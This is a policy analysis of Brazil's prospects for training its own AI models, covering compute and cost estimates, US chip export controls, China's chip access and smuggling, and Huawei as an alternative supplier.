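The column that assumes half the money goes to chips is more realistic, because the contract also has to pay for networks, at least 50 petabytes of storage, installation, staff training and five years of support. A Brazilian buyer would also face import duty. At a slightly higher price of $33,000 per chip, plus 30 per cent for the surrounding equipment and then a 16 per cent duty, the budget covers about 3,900 H100s.

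The site's power limit supports the same conclusion. FACC's August terms limit the machine to 3 megawatts, including storage and networking. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 6,200 of them would need 4.3 megawatts for the chips alone, while 3,100 would need 2.2. To reach 7,200 petaflops within the limit, the supplier would have to offer newer chips that do more work per watt, or count operations in a less precise number format. An H100 works about twice as fast in an 8-bit format, so the target would then correspond to only 3,600 H100s.

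If the machine reaches its target in the usual format, a 90-day run would use 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the all-chips estimate. Running it for a year at 60 per cent of peak would raise the all-chips figure to about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, still less than a quarter of Grok 4's training compute. Other users would lose access for that year and would presumably object.

At fivefold growth a year, a ratio of 240 amounts to a lag of about three and a half years. A 90-day run at the official target would use roughly as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. A model trained with that compute now would be considerably better than GPT-4, because algorithms have improved since. But if the trend continued until the end of 2028, when the machine might arrive, the largest runs would use more than 5,000 times as much compute as the 90-day run.

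### A model that Brazil could afford

*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz et al., 2025) examines what Brazil and Mexico could train if they gave up on reaching the frontier. The goal is a "strategically sufficient" model, which the country can audit and adapt and which is good enough for education, legal reasoning and administration. The paper's benchmark is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a tenth as much as GPT-4. In 2025 it still scored within about ten percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a general index of quality.

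The study fixes the training compute and varies the chip (the H100 or the older A100) and the length of the run (90 or 150 days). It calculates the number of chips with the usual formula for training compute, assuming that an H100 has a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 8-bit format and runs at 55 per cent of that peak. It then adds 30 per cent to the price of the chips for other equipment and estimates the electricity. Each case is checked against three limits: 50,000 chips, from American export rules of the time; 10 megawatts, beyond which a city site usually needs its own substation; and $52 million, the first-year investment in a Mexican internet programme.

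All the cases pass. Malagon and colleagues put the cost at $8–14 million with H100s and $19–32 million with A100s, because it takes more than six times as many of the older chips. Electricity costs less than $0.4 million in every case. They conclude that governments short of chips should train for longer, since a 150-day run needs 40 per cent fewer chips than a 90-day one.

The study's totals are probably too low. They appear to omit the 16 per cent duty on chips that it reports for Brazil, since its costs there are almost identical to those for Mexico, which charges no duty. Its formula gives 350 H100s for a 90-day run, and these would cost about $17 million with the duty. The assumed speed of each chip is also optimistic. At 40 per cent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, as in the Macaíba estimate, the same run would need about 960 H100s and cost $48 million, just inside the study's budget limit.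 These figures exclude spending on researchers, data and preliminary experiments.

These corrections do not change the study's main conclusion that money should not stop Brazil from training a useful model of its own, since even $48 million is only a quarter of the Macaíba budget. The study also found that export controls were no obstacle because every case fell far below the 50,000-chip limit, but that finding is out of date because Brazil now needs a licence for advanced AI chips.

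### The case for spending it on something smaller

Some Brazilians think the government is spending its AI money on the wrong things. In *Brazil's AI Development Strategy Needs an Edge Layer*, Cordova (2026) argues that the national debate focuses too much on frontier models and data centres. She would put more money into "edge AI", meaning small, specialised models that run on local hardware. These could spot defects on a textile line, predict when a packaging machine will fail or monitor structures at a mine. None of these jobs needs a frontier model, and she notes that many Chinese manufacturers prefer small models for them.

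Her argument is largely about employment. She cites a July 2026 Getulio Vargas Foundation study of a model 100-megawatt data centre, which found that 85 per cent of the jobs are in construction and about 4 per cent in permanent operation and maintenance. Local systems would need technicians all over the country to install and repair them. She also contrasts the supercomputers with the state of elementary schools, only 27 per cent of which have a computer lab.

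The employment figures are a stronger argument against large commercial data centres than against the 3-megawatt public machine Brazil is buying for research and training. The small models also need to be trained somewhere, and Macaíba would be a suitable place. But Cordova is right that a supercomputer does little for a factory that has nobody to maintain its equipment. Edge AI would still need foreign chips, though it could use cheaper, more ordinary ones that are harder for any government to withhold.

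Arcuri (2026), in *Como ter soberania digital sem uma IA nacional?*, suggests that Brazil could gain some autonomy without a national AI by using ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a field and how they relate. An organisation that keeps its knowledge in this form can, at least in principle, use it with one model and later switch to another.

### Money, chips or people

Money is the tightest limit on building a frontier model in Brazil. Buying 1.5 million H100s at $31,000 each would cost about $46 billion, a hundred times the August package, and the chips would start to fall behind the frontier within months. The 145,000 H100s needed to match Grok 4 in 100 days would cost about $4.5 billion. Brazil's economy produces more than $2 trillion a year, so the country could afford the smaller sum if it treated AI as a national emergency. The obstacle would then be getting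 the chips, because an order of that size would need either US approval or a Chinese supplier with many chips to spare.

Electricity is a lesser problem. The 3-megawatt limit applies to one site, and Malagon and colleagues report that industrial districts around São Paulo routinely supply 5 to 15 megawatts without a dedicated substation. Macaíba's state, Rio Grande do Norte, leads Brazil in wind power. But a one-gigawatt frontier site would probably require years of work on the grid.

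The shortage of people is harder to measure. The tender would require the supplier to help train 5,000 Brazilians over five years, but designing a large training run takes different skills from operating a supercomputer. The supply of future engineers also looks small. Cordova cites a survey in which only 12 per cent of high school students wanted to study engineering, and Brazil again scored below the average for rich countries in the latest international mathematics tests. At the frontier, the shortage is also partly a matter of money. Leicht's plan for a rival to the American companies set aside $65 billion for staff.

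The order of obstacles changes for a model like DeepSeek-V3. Brazil has budgeted several times what one would cost, and may well have enough researchers, since the methods are public and the training run is comparatively small. But it doesn't have the advanced chips, about a thousand in one building, that it would need. It cannot make them and has so far failed to buy them. A refused licence would hurt this project far more than it would hurt a Brazilian frontier model, which nobody has funded. A treaty might also forbid the project, depending on where the members set the threshold.

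## Controlling the chips: American export licences

Very few countries could make the advanced chips that Brazil lacks. A few companies dominate each stage of chip production, nearly all in the United States or countries that work closely with it.

### From a design in California to a server in Brazil

Nvidia's engineers in California design the H100, laying out about 80 billion transistors, the tiny switches that carry out calculations. They use specialised design software, which comes mainly from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and from Germany's Siemens. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends the design as a set of files to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the great majority of the world's advanced AI chips.

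TSMC builds the circuit in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch material away or deposit more. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that can print with it. These machines cost well over $100 million each. Their mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany, and ASML's Californian subsidiary developed their light source. Much of the other equipment comes from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and from Tokyo Electron in Japan.

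The processor also needs very fast memory beside it to keep it supplied with data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory. TSMC mounts the memory and the processor on one base. Companies such as Foxconn in Taiwan or Dell in the United States then put the finished chips into servers, usually eight to a server.

Many firms can assemble a server, but a buyer who loses access to TSMC's factories, or a factory that loses access to ASML's machines, has almost no other supplier. China is trying to rebuild the whole supply chain at home, with far more money than Brazil could raise. Copying a chip also requires a chip factory, unlike copying a data set or a research paper, which anyone can do.

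### American law in a Taiwanese factory

A server could travel from Taiwan to Brazil without passing through the United States, so an ordinary export law would not apply to it. The United States closes this gap with the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to a foreign-made item that meets two conditions:

- American technology or software went directly into producing the item, or the factory used essential equipment that itself derives from American technology or software.
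- The item is of a controlled type and is going to a destination, buyer or use that the rule covers.

Every advanced chip factory outside China uses American machines and software, so in practice any advanced AI chip they make meets the first condition. These chips also meet the second, because the version of the rule that applies to them covers destinations worldwide. Buying from a European supplier would therefore not avoid the law. The French company Bull builds AI supercomputers, but C-Level Folha's *Compra de supercomputador de IA por Lula dependerá de aval* (2026) notes that they contain equipment designed in the United States and made in Taiwan, so Brazil would need American approval for those too.

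The US government has extended this reach several times. A December 2024 rule brought more foreign-made goods under American jurisdiction (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). It created two foreign direct product rules and controlled exports of high-bandwidth memory, to slow China's progress in advanced AI and chipmaking (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*).

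A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, set out extra checks for chip factories and packaging companies in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). These companies must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The bureau has since made this harder to show for chips from designers it has not approved. The presumption may also affect Brazil's long-term plan to design its own chips on the open RISC-V standard, because the partners would probably have to send an advanced design to a foreign factory.

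Foreign companies comply because the United States can fine them, prosecute them or cut them off from machines and customers they can't replace. But American companies can't replace ASML or TSMC either. If the Dutch and Taiwanese governments saw the controls as unreasonable, the United States would find them much harder to enforce.

### A quota for most of the world

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to use these powers on a global scale. The AI Diffusion Rule divided the world into three groups:

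| Group | Examples | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | Few restrictions |
| Most other countries | Brazil, India, Poland, Switzerland | A national quota, with exceptions |
| Countries under American arms embargoes | China, Russia, Iran | Almost none |

The quota was measured in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Each country in the middle group could import 790 million TPP by the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Bahia Notícias' *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições para comprar chips* reports that Brazil could have raised its limit by reaching an agreement with Washington, and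 that there were exceptions for small orders and authorised data-centre operators. The rule also introduced export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models.

Nvidia and Oracle argued that the rule would hurt American technology, and Microsoft warned that countries in the middle group would turn to China. The European Commission complained because the rule put ten EU members in the top group and the other 17 in the middle one, although the EU is a single market. In May 2025, days before the main requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. The text remained in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed most of it, including the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

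The quotas never came into force, so nobody knows whether officials could have enforced them. They would have limited how much computing power could accumulate in any one country outside the group of close partners, but not the world's total. A hundred countries using their full quotas would have owned 5 million H100s. The limit on each country would also have been fairly loose at first. By the usual formula, 50,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak for 100 days provide 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train Grok 4. As training runs grew, a country with the same quota would have fallen further behind every year.

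The episode is more informative about politics. A global quota requires the supplier to rank friendly countries, and most governments will dislike their place in the ranking. Companies that lose sales have the motive and the means to lobby against the quota. One election was enough to end the scheme because no treaty bound the United States to keep it. Another president might have kept the rule, and the objections might have faded. Even so, a cap that has to last for decades needs some protection against a change of government in the supplier country.

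### The November 2026 rule

The Trump administration's replacement, issued hurriedly after a scandal, has no national quotas. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

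Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department used its powers under a 2018 law to skip the usual consultation. The department released the 132-page rule on 16 November. The rule took effect on 19 November, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

One part of the new system requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, or to transfer them within one of those countries. Related software and technology also need licences. The supplier applies, and American officials decide case by case, considering national security and foreign policy. They may also consider how well Brazil polices its own exports and whether it cooperates with American inspectors. Exports to some Middle Eastern countries need licences too, but Bahia Notícias reports that there is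 a presumption of approval for those applications. The new system therefore still ranks countries, though less openly than the Diffusion Rule did.

A buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States doesn't need one of these country-based licences. Instead, Washington receives monthly reports on the chips, their processing capacity, the quantities and everyone involved in the transaction, according to *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026). The American company Equinix, which is expanding its data centres in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro, could therefore import chips on easier terms than a Brazilian competitor.

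Another part of the rule applies worldwide and concerns the customers of data centres. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China or another arms-embargoed country. This limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. The limit applies to the total across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading the work over several buildings. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

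A cluster of 760 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak for 90 days would provide around 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little less than it took to train DeepSeek-V3. So the bureau has set the limit far below the frontier, near the amount needed to train a useful general-purpose model. It makes an exception for the systems that online shops and social media companies use, which officials consider less of a threat.

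This part of the rule still applies after the chips are delivered. If their owner later rents computing power above the limit to Chinese companies, that change of use also needs a licence, even if the owner took no part in the original export. Brazil's government might have to monitor such use, because its partners for the Rio computing centre, Huawei and iFlytek, are Chinese. If the planned machine in Macaíba reaches its target in the 16-bit format, it will have about 115 million TPP. Letting a Chinese partner use slightly more than a tenth of it would exceed the limit.

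### Why Brazil is on the list

The official purpose is to stop Chinese companies from getting round the ban on selling them the best American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the target as "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". The rule states that the five countries carry a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips might reach a buyer or be put to a use that Washington has not authorised. Neither document presents Brazilian AI as the problem. Queiroz points out that the rule names no Brazilian company and gives no specific evidence of diversion in Brazil, so he regards the listing as a precaution.

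The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason is a construction site at Pecém, a port in the north-eastern state of Ceará. Souza's *Data center no Brasil* also points to Ceará, where TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, has a data-centre project. This explanation would fit the stated purpose quite well, although the exception for social media might cover some of what ByteDance does there.

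Brazil's foreign policy may have counted against it too. The government has not joined the American-led Pax Silica alliance, and the Trump administration had already criticised Brazil's export controls. But it is hard to tell whether the United States was worried about diversion or annoyed that Brazil buys from Huawei, since either would lead to the same licence requirement.

The exemption for American-owned companies can also be read in two ways. Washington has reasonable grounds to trust these companies with chips, because it can question and punish a company at home more easily than one in Brazil. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over Brazilian ones.

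### Using licences to deny Brazil AI

If a later administration did want to keep Brazil from building its own AI, it would hardly need to change the rule, because "foreign policy" is broad enough to justify almost any decision. Bjorn Beam of Arcano Research, a consultancy, told C-Level Folha that the Commerce Department formally issues the licence, but the departments of State, Defense and Energy can review it. If they disagree, the question goes to cabinet level, and the president has the final say.

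Washington could also get much of what it wanted without refusing a licence, by delaying its answer or attaching conditions. Beam expects the White House to approve the Macaíba machine but demand concessions, and thinks that clear limits on who may use it would strengthen Brazil's case. Alcides Peron, a professor of international relations at the University of Campinas, expects that Brazil's government will have to explain its contract with Huawei. Conditions like these would give the United States a say in how Brazil runs its national computer.

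A refusal would stop the Macaíba purchase, because Nvidia and AMD, both American, are the main companies able to supply what the tender describes. American-owned data centres in Brazil could still import AI chips and rent them to Brazilian customers. The computing power would then be in Brazil but foreign-owned, which is roughly the dependence that Brazil's AI plan is meant to reduce.

Galão (2026) reports in *Batalha dos chips e guerra comercial reacendem briga Lula-Trump* that President Trump has also threatened to stop American companies from building data centres abroad and to tax those that continue. If he did both, Brazil would find it hard to get new American chips into the country, whoever owned them.

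If the United States refused a licence, Brazil's obvious alternative would be to rent chips abroad. The worldwide control on remote access covers customers from China and other embargoed countries, but not Brazilian ones. Training a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 960 H100s for 90 days, or 2.1 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $6 million, far less than buying the chips. Brazil could then bring the weights home and run the model on far fewer chips. To prevent this, the United States would have to extend the remote-access control to Brazilian customers. It now has the legal means to do so, but treating Brazil like a country under an arms embargo would be very awkward.

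Export licences have less effect on chips Brazil already owns, which would keep working. Replacement chips would need an export licence, and some software updates might too. The perpetual software licence that Brazil's tender demands would only partly help, because a contract with Nvidia can't bind the American government.

Export licences are therefore a strong control on frontier models but a fairly weak one on modest models. An order for the 145,000 H100s needed to match Grok 4 could not pass as routine, and renting that many for three months would be just as conspicuous. A thousand chips are easier to rent, or to buy through an intermediary.

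The Diffusion Rule would have been less strict about that smaller project. It let a single buyer import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence and without counting against the national quota, so a Brazilian laboratory could have ordered its thousand chips and notified the authorities. Under the November rule, the same laboratory has to wait for approval.

### Brazil's response

The government was cautious at first. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported on 17 November that officials were still assessing the effects. Two days later the science ministry declined to comment to C-Level Folha. Officials from that ministry and the foreign ministry said anonymously that it made no sense to treat a government as a suspected smuggler. That objection is reasonable for the supercomputer, since a publicly funded machine in a known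 building is an unlikely source of missing chips. It is less persuasive against the rule as a whole, which mostly concerns private data centres and their customers.

Companies were more outspoken. The software industry association ABES warned that the rule could raise costs, hold back investment in AI and put Brazilian companies at a disadvantage against American ones, according to *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA* (Lucas, 2026). ABES asked the government and industry to approach Washington together. Data centres matter a good deal to both, because Brazil offers tax incentives to attract them through the Redata scheme. Brazil imported $6.8 billion of semiconductors, including memory and data-centre processors, in the first nine months of 2026, 51 per cent more than a year earlier.

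Peron thinks that the rule makes it harder for Brazil to diversify its suppliers and that few partners would match the technology transfer Huawei has offered. If he is right, an American demand to drop Huawei would force Brazil to choose between the two halves of its plan.

The licences also came during a wider quarrel. In the same week, Brazil asked the World Trade Organization to investigate American tariffs, and Trump said he had told the Philippines to stop buying Brazilian food. The United States blocked the tariff request on 24 November, but Galão expects Brazil to repeat it in December, when an American objection can no longer stop an investigation. Trump had called Brazil's October election fraudulent, though he also said he gets on well with Lula. Foreign policy is one of the grounds for refusing a licence, so a dispute about beef or steel could decide whether a Brazilian university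 gets its chips.

Press coverage of the rule's first week reports no decision on a Brazilian application. Later decisions may be hard to follow, because American law generally keeps licence applications confidential and a refusal may become public only if the buyer or seller discloses it. A decision on the Macaíba machine has to wait until Brazil chooses a supplier.

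## China as a target of chip controls and as a rival supplier

China has been under American chip controls since October 2022, which makes it the best existing test of whether denying a country chips works. Brazil has needed American licences for only a few weeks, too short a time to judge their effect. China is also the only country that might sell Brazil advanced AI chips against the US government's wishes.

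### Four years of changing controls

The United States put Huawei on a list of restricted companies in 2019 and first restricted advanced chip exports to all of China in 2022. It has revised the 2022 rules repeatedly since then, sometimes loosening them.

| Date | American decision | What Chinese firms could still buy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on all chips above set limits | Nvidia's A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market |
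| October 2023 | Tighter limits, ending sales of the A800 and H800 | From February 2024, the much weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | The H20, but no more of the best foreign memory for China's own chips |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Very little |
| July 2025 | End of the H20 restriction | The H20, until Chinese regulators stepped in |
| December 2025 | Approval of H200 sales | The H200, at least on paper |

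Regulators in Beijing banned purchases of the H20, ostensibly to promote Chinese alternatives, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, describes the H200 as the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for China, but its shipments had stalled by the spring, according to *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). China's access to chips has therefore been restricted partially and inconsistently, and a steadier regime might have had more effect.

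### How far behind Chinese models are

American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, as measured by Epoch AI's capabilities index. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. In April 2026, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). CAISI thinks the gap is widening, but The Decoder, a technology news site, suspects CAISI of a political agenda and points to an independent index on which the gap has stayed roughly constant.

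In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which made the gap look much smaller. Only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on a general ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). Kimi K3 beat both in a test of front-end coding (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up.

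That conclusion seems premature, because Kimi K3 did significantly worse than the newest frontier models in the cyber tests described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reports that UK AISI had earlier put open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. On most of these measures, China is still several months behind.

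None of the measures shows how much of the gap is due to chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips China made itself. If Chinese training runs were smaller than American ones in the same proportion, and the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, Chinese developers would be about 15 months behind in compute. They would be somewhat less far behind in capability, because algorithms also improve. The chip shortage is therefore large enough to explain the whole gap.

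But Chinese developers are also short of money. The country's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they might have trained smaller models even if Nvidia had been free to sell to them. The clearest sign of a chip shortage relates more to serving customers than to training models. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers four days after it launched Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*).

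### How Chinese firms kept access

Nvidia kept selling chips to China legally for two and a half years by making special versions for that market. Chinese firms bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal in computing power to about 220,000 H100s, before the April 2025 restriction.

Chinese chip makers also stockpiled parts. In the last months of 2024, before the memory controls took effect, they bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI, which expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei used an intermediary to buy roughly $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC in 2024. Engineers who took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

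Smuggling may have brought in more computing power than the H20 did. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90 per cent confidence range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers approached the figure from two sides:

- Diversion: they added up chips that prosecutors or journalists had reported as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They then made allowances for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody had detected, which gave a median of about 530,000.
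- Resale: they multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each might sell, which gave a median of about 700,000.

The range is wide largely because the researchers could only place the detection rate between 10 and 80 per cent. Two cases make up most of the reported total, and neither is settled. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, but explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China in the indictment.

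Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. The think tank CNAS (2025), whose method Epoch AI partly borrowed, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

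A smuggled shipment that would hardly matter to a frontier project could be enough for a smaller one. One broker on Epoch AI's list arranged an order of 2,400 chips for $120 million, more than twice as many chips as Brazil would need for a model like DeepSeek-V3.

Until last month, Chinese companies could also legally rent the chips they could not import. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes firms renting them by the hour in Thailand and Malaysia. The American government says Moonshot trained models partly on rented foreign machines and also bought banned Blackwell systems (Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). Bloomberg later obtained documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers inside China containing banned B300 chips. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan (2026), in *Documents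 show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).

In early November, Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia capacity in Europe too (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). The November rule now restricts such rentals. According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to all rented chips. That would slow the company considerably, but it would still be able to compete.

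### Delay or stimulus

Supporters of the controls can point to how far Huawei's chips lag behind Nvidia's. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, has no access to the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI expects this to keep Huawei's chips three to four years behind until at least 2030. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so it went back to Nvidia chips.

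Critics reply that the controls have given Chinese chip makers a captive market. Nvidia had 90 per cent of China's AI compute before the controls, according to Epoch AI. TrendForce forecasts that foreign suppliers will have 21 per cent of the country's AI server market in 2026, down from 34 per cent in 2025 (Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion this year. Its new customers also help it improve its software, one of its main weaknesses, by finding faults.

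Market share in China is weak evidence that the controls have backfired, because it shows who sells chips there, not how many chips the country has. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips, and Epoch AI found that their share had fallen over time. Even without the controls, Beijing might have pushed domestic chips, as its own ban on the H20 suggests.

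The balance could change after 2030, when Huawei plans its first AI chip with stacked layers of circuits. Stacking would fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography machines. A regime intended to last ten years could probably tolerate a stronger Chinese chip industry at the end, but one intended to last for decades would have to plan for it.

### Huawei's chips

Huawei's best current chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for 2026. The Ascend's price is assumed because Huawei has not published one.

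| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Leading chip | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Peak speed, 4-bit format | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops |
| Memory speed | 4 terabytes per second | 8 terabytes per second |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Chips of all types, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. The Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, of 1 to 2 per cent of American output. Huawei makes up for some of the difference by linking more chips together, and says its next system will connect 8,192. But traffic between distant chips in a system that large can get congested, and Huawei has not published measurements of how well the system handles it.

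Memory is the tightest limit on production. Only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Half will use a slower type of memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled parts. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. In early December 2026, Huawei asked prospective buyers of the coming Ascend 960DT to find their own memory (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*).

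These shortages leave few chips for export. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* that Huawei has raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60 per cent. DeepSeek alone wants at least 160,000 of them for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Huawei leads a state-backed campaign to sell Chinese technology abroad and is exploring Malaysia and Egypt as markets for its AI chips. In September the company brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

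### What Chinese companies offer Brazil

Brazil's planned Rio computing centre would take a tiny part of Huawei's output. Its budget is 1.276 billion reais, or about $246 million. If half of that went on chips at $20,000 each, Brazil would get about 6,200, or 0.4 per cent of this year's production. These would be equivalent to about 3,100 H100s, the same as the more realistic estimate for the American machine in Macaíba. If the 60 per cent price rise comes on top of the assumed price, Brazil would get the equivalent of about 1,900 H100s.

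On paper, that is still enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in 90 days. But Brazilian engineers would be using software that DeepSeek's engineers could not get to work, and would probably depend on Huawei's staff for a long time. China could not easily supply a Brazilian frontier project, because matching Grok 4 in 100 days would take 145,000 H100-equivalents. That is about a sixth of everything Huawei will produce in 2026, and Chinese developers are already competing for those chips.

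Huawei and the government have yet to finalise the Rio project. In mid-November the national research network was still adjusting its memorandum with Huawei, according to C-Level Folha's *IA chinesa avança no Brasil com preço da nuvem 40% menor* (2026).

Chinese cloud companies are already well established in Brazil. Huawei says its cloud business there has grown by 205 per cent in three years, and Tencent reports 300 per cent. Price is the main attraction. Tencent charges $24 for each terabyte stored, against $32.60 for Microsoft, $34.10 for Huawei and $40.50 for Amazon. These are storage prices, and the services differ in how many backup copies they keep, so they are a poor guide to the cost of training a model.

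São Paulo's state data-processing company uses Tencent's facial recognition, and the Federal District's metro is testing Tencent's palm recognition. A government that builds public services on such tools will find it harder to switch providers than one that only rents storage. Chinese clouds do little to help countries get around American chip controls, because companies headquartered in China need a licence for Nvidia's best chips even in Brazil.

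Bjorn Beam, the consultant who expects conditions on the Macaíba licence, thinks dealing with Chinese suppliers could hurt American investment, because the White House favours members of the Pax Silica alliance. He gives the example of Argentina, which has secured a $7 billion American financing package for minerals, energy and infrastructure.

### American claims over Huawei chips

The United States claims some authority over Huawei's chips even after they leave China. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that anyone who used the Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D without American permission risked breaking US export law. Its reason was that Huawei had probably breached the controls by designing the chips with American software or having them made on American equipment. The bureau first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world was a violation, then softened the wording.

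China's commerce ministry threatened legal action against anyone who helped enforce the guidance. A Brazilian data centre could therefore get into trouble with Washington for running Huawei chips, or with Beijing for cancelling an order on American instructions. The guidance predates the Ascend 950, but its reasoning probably applies to that chip too.

The United States would find this claim harder to enforce than a licence refusal, because it would have no shipment to stop. It could still threaten a Brazilian operator with fines or with the loss of American technology. A public research network might take that threat seriously, because it needs American equipment for much of its other work.

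### Why denial needs every supplier

If Washington refused to license the Macaíba machine and Beijing were willing to provide a substitute, Brazil would still get a machine, though it would be harder to use and might arrive later. The United States would lose the sale and any influence over how Brazil used the computer. As long as one capable supplier is willing to sell, a buyer can get as much as that supplier can spare.

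Countries trying to deny AI to others are like a cartel, a group of sellers that agree to hold back supply. Each member does better by selling while the others hold back, and the less the others sell, the more it can charge. A member that breaks the agreement by selling chips also gains a customer that will need its software, repairs and replacements for years. The agreement can still hold if members notice cheating and can punish it, or if they all value denying AI to others more than the sales.

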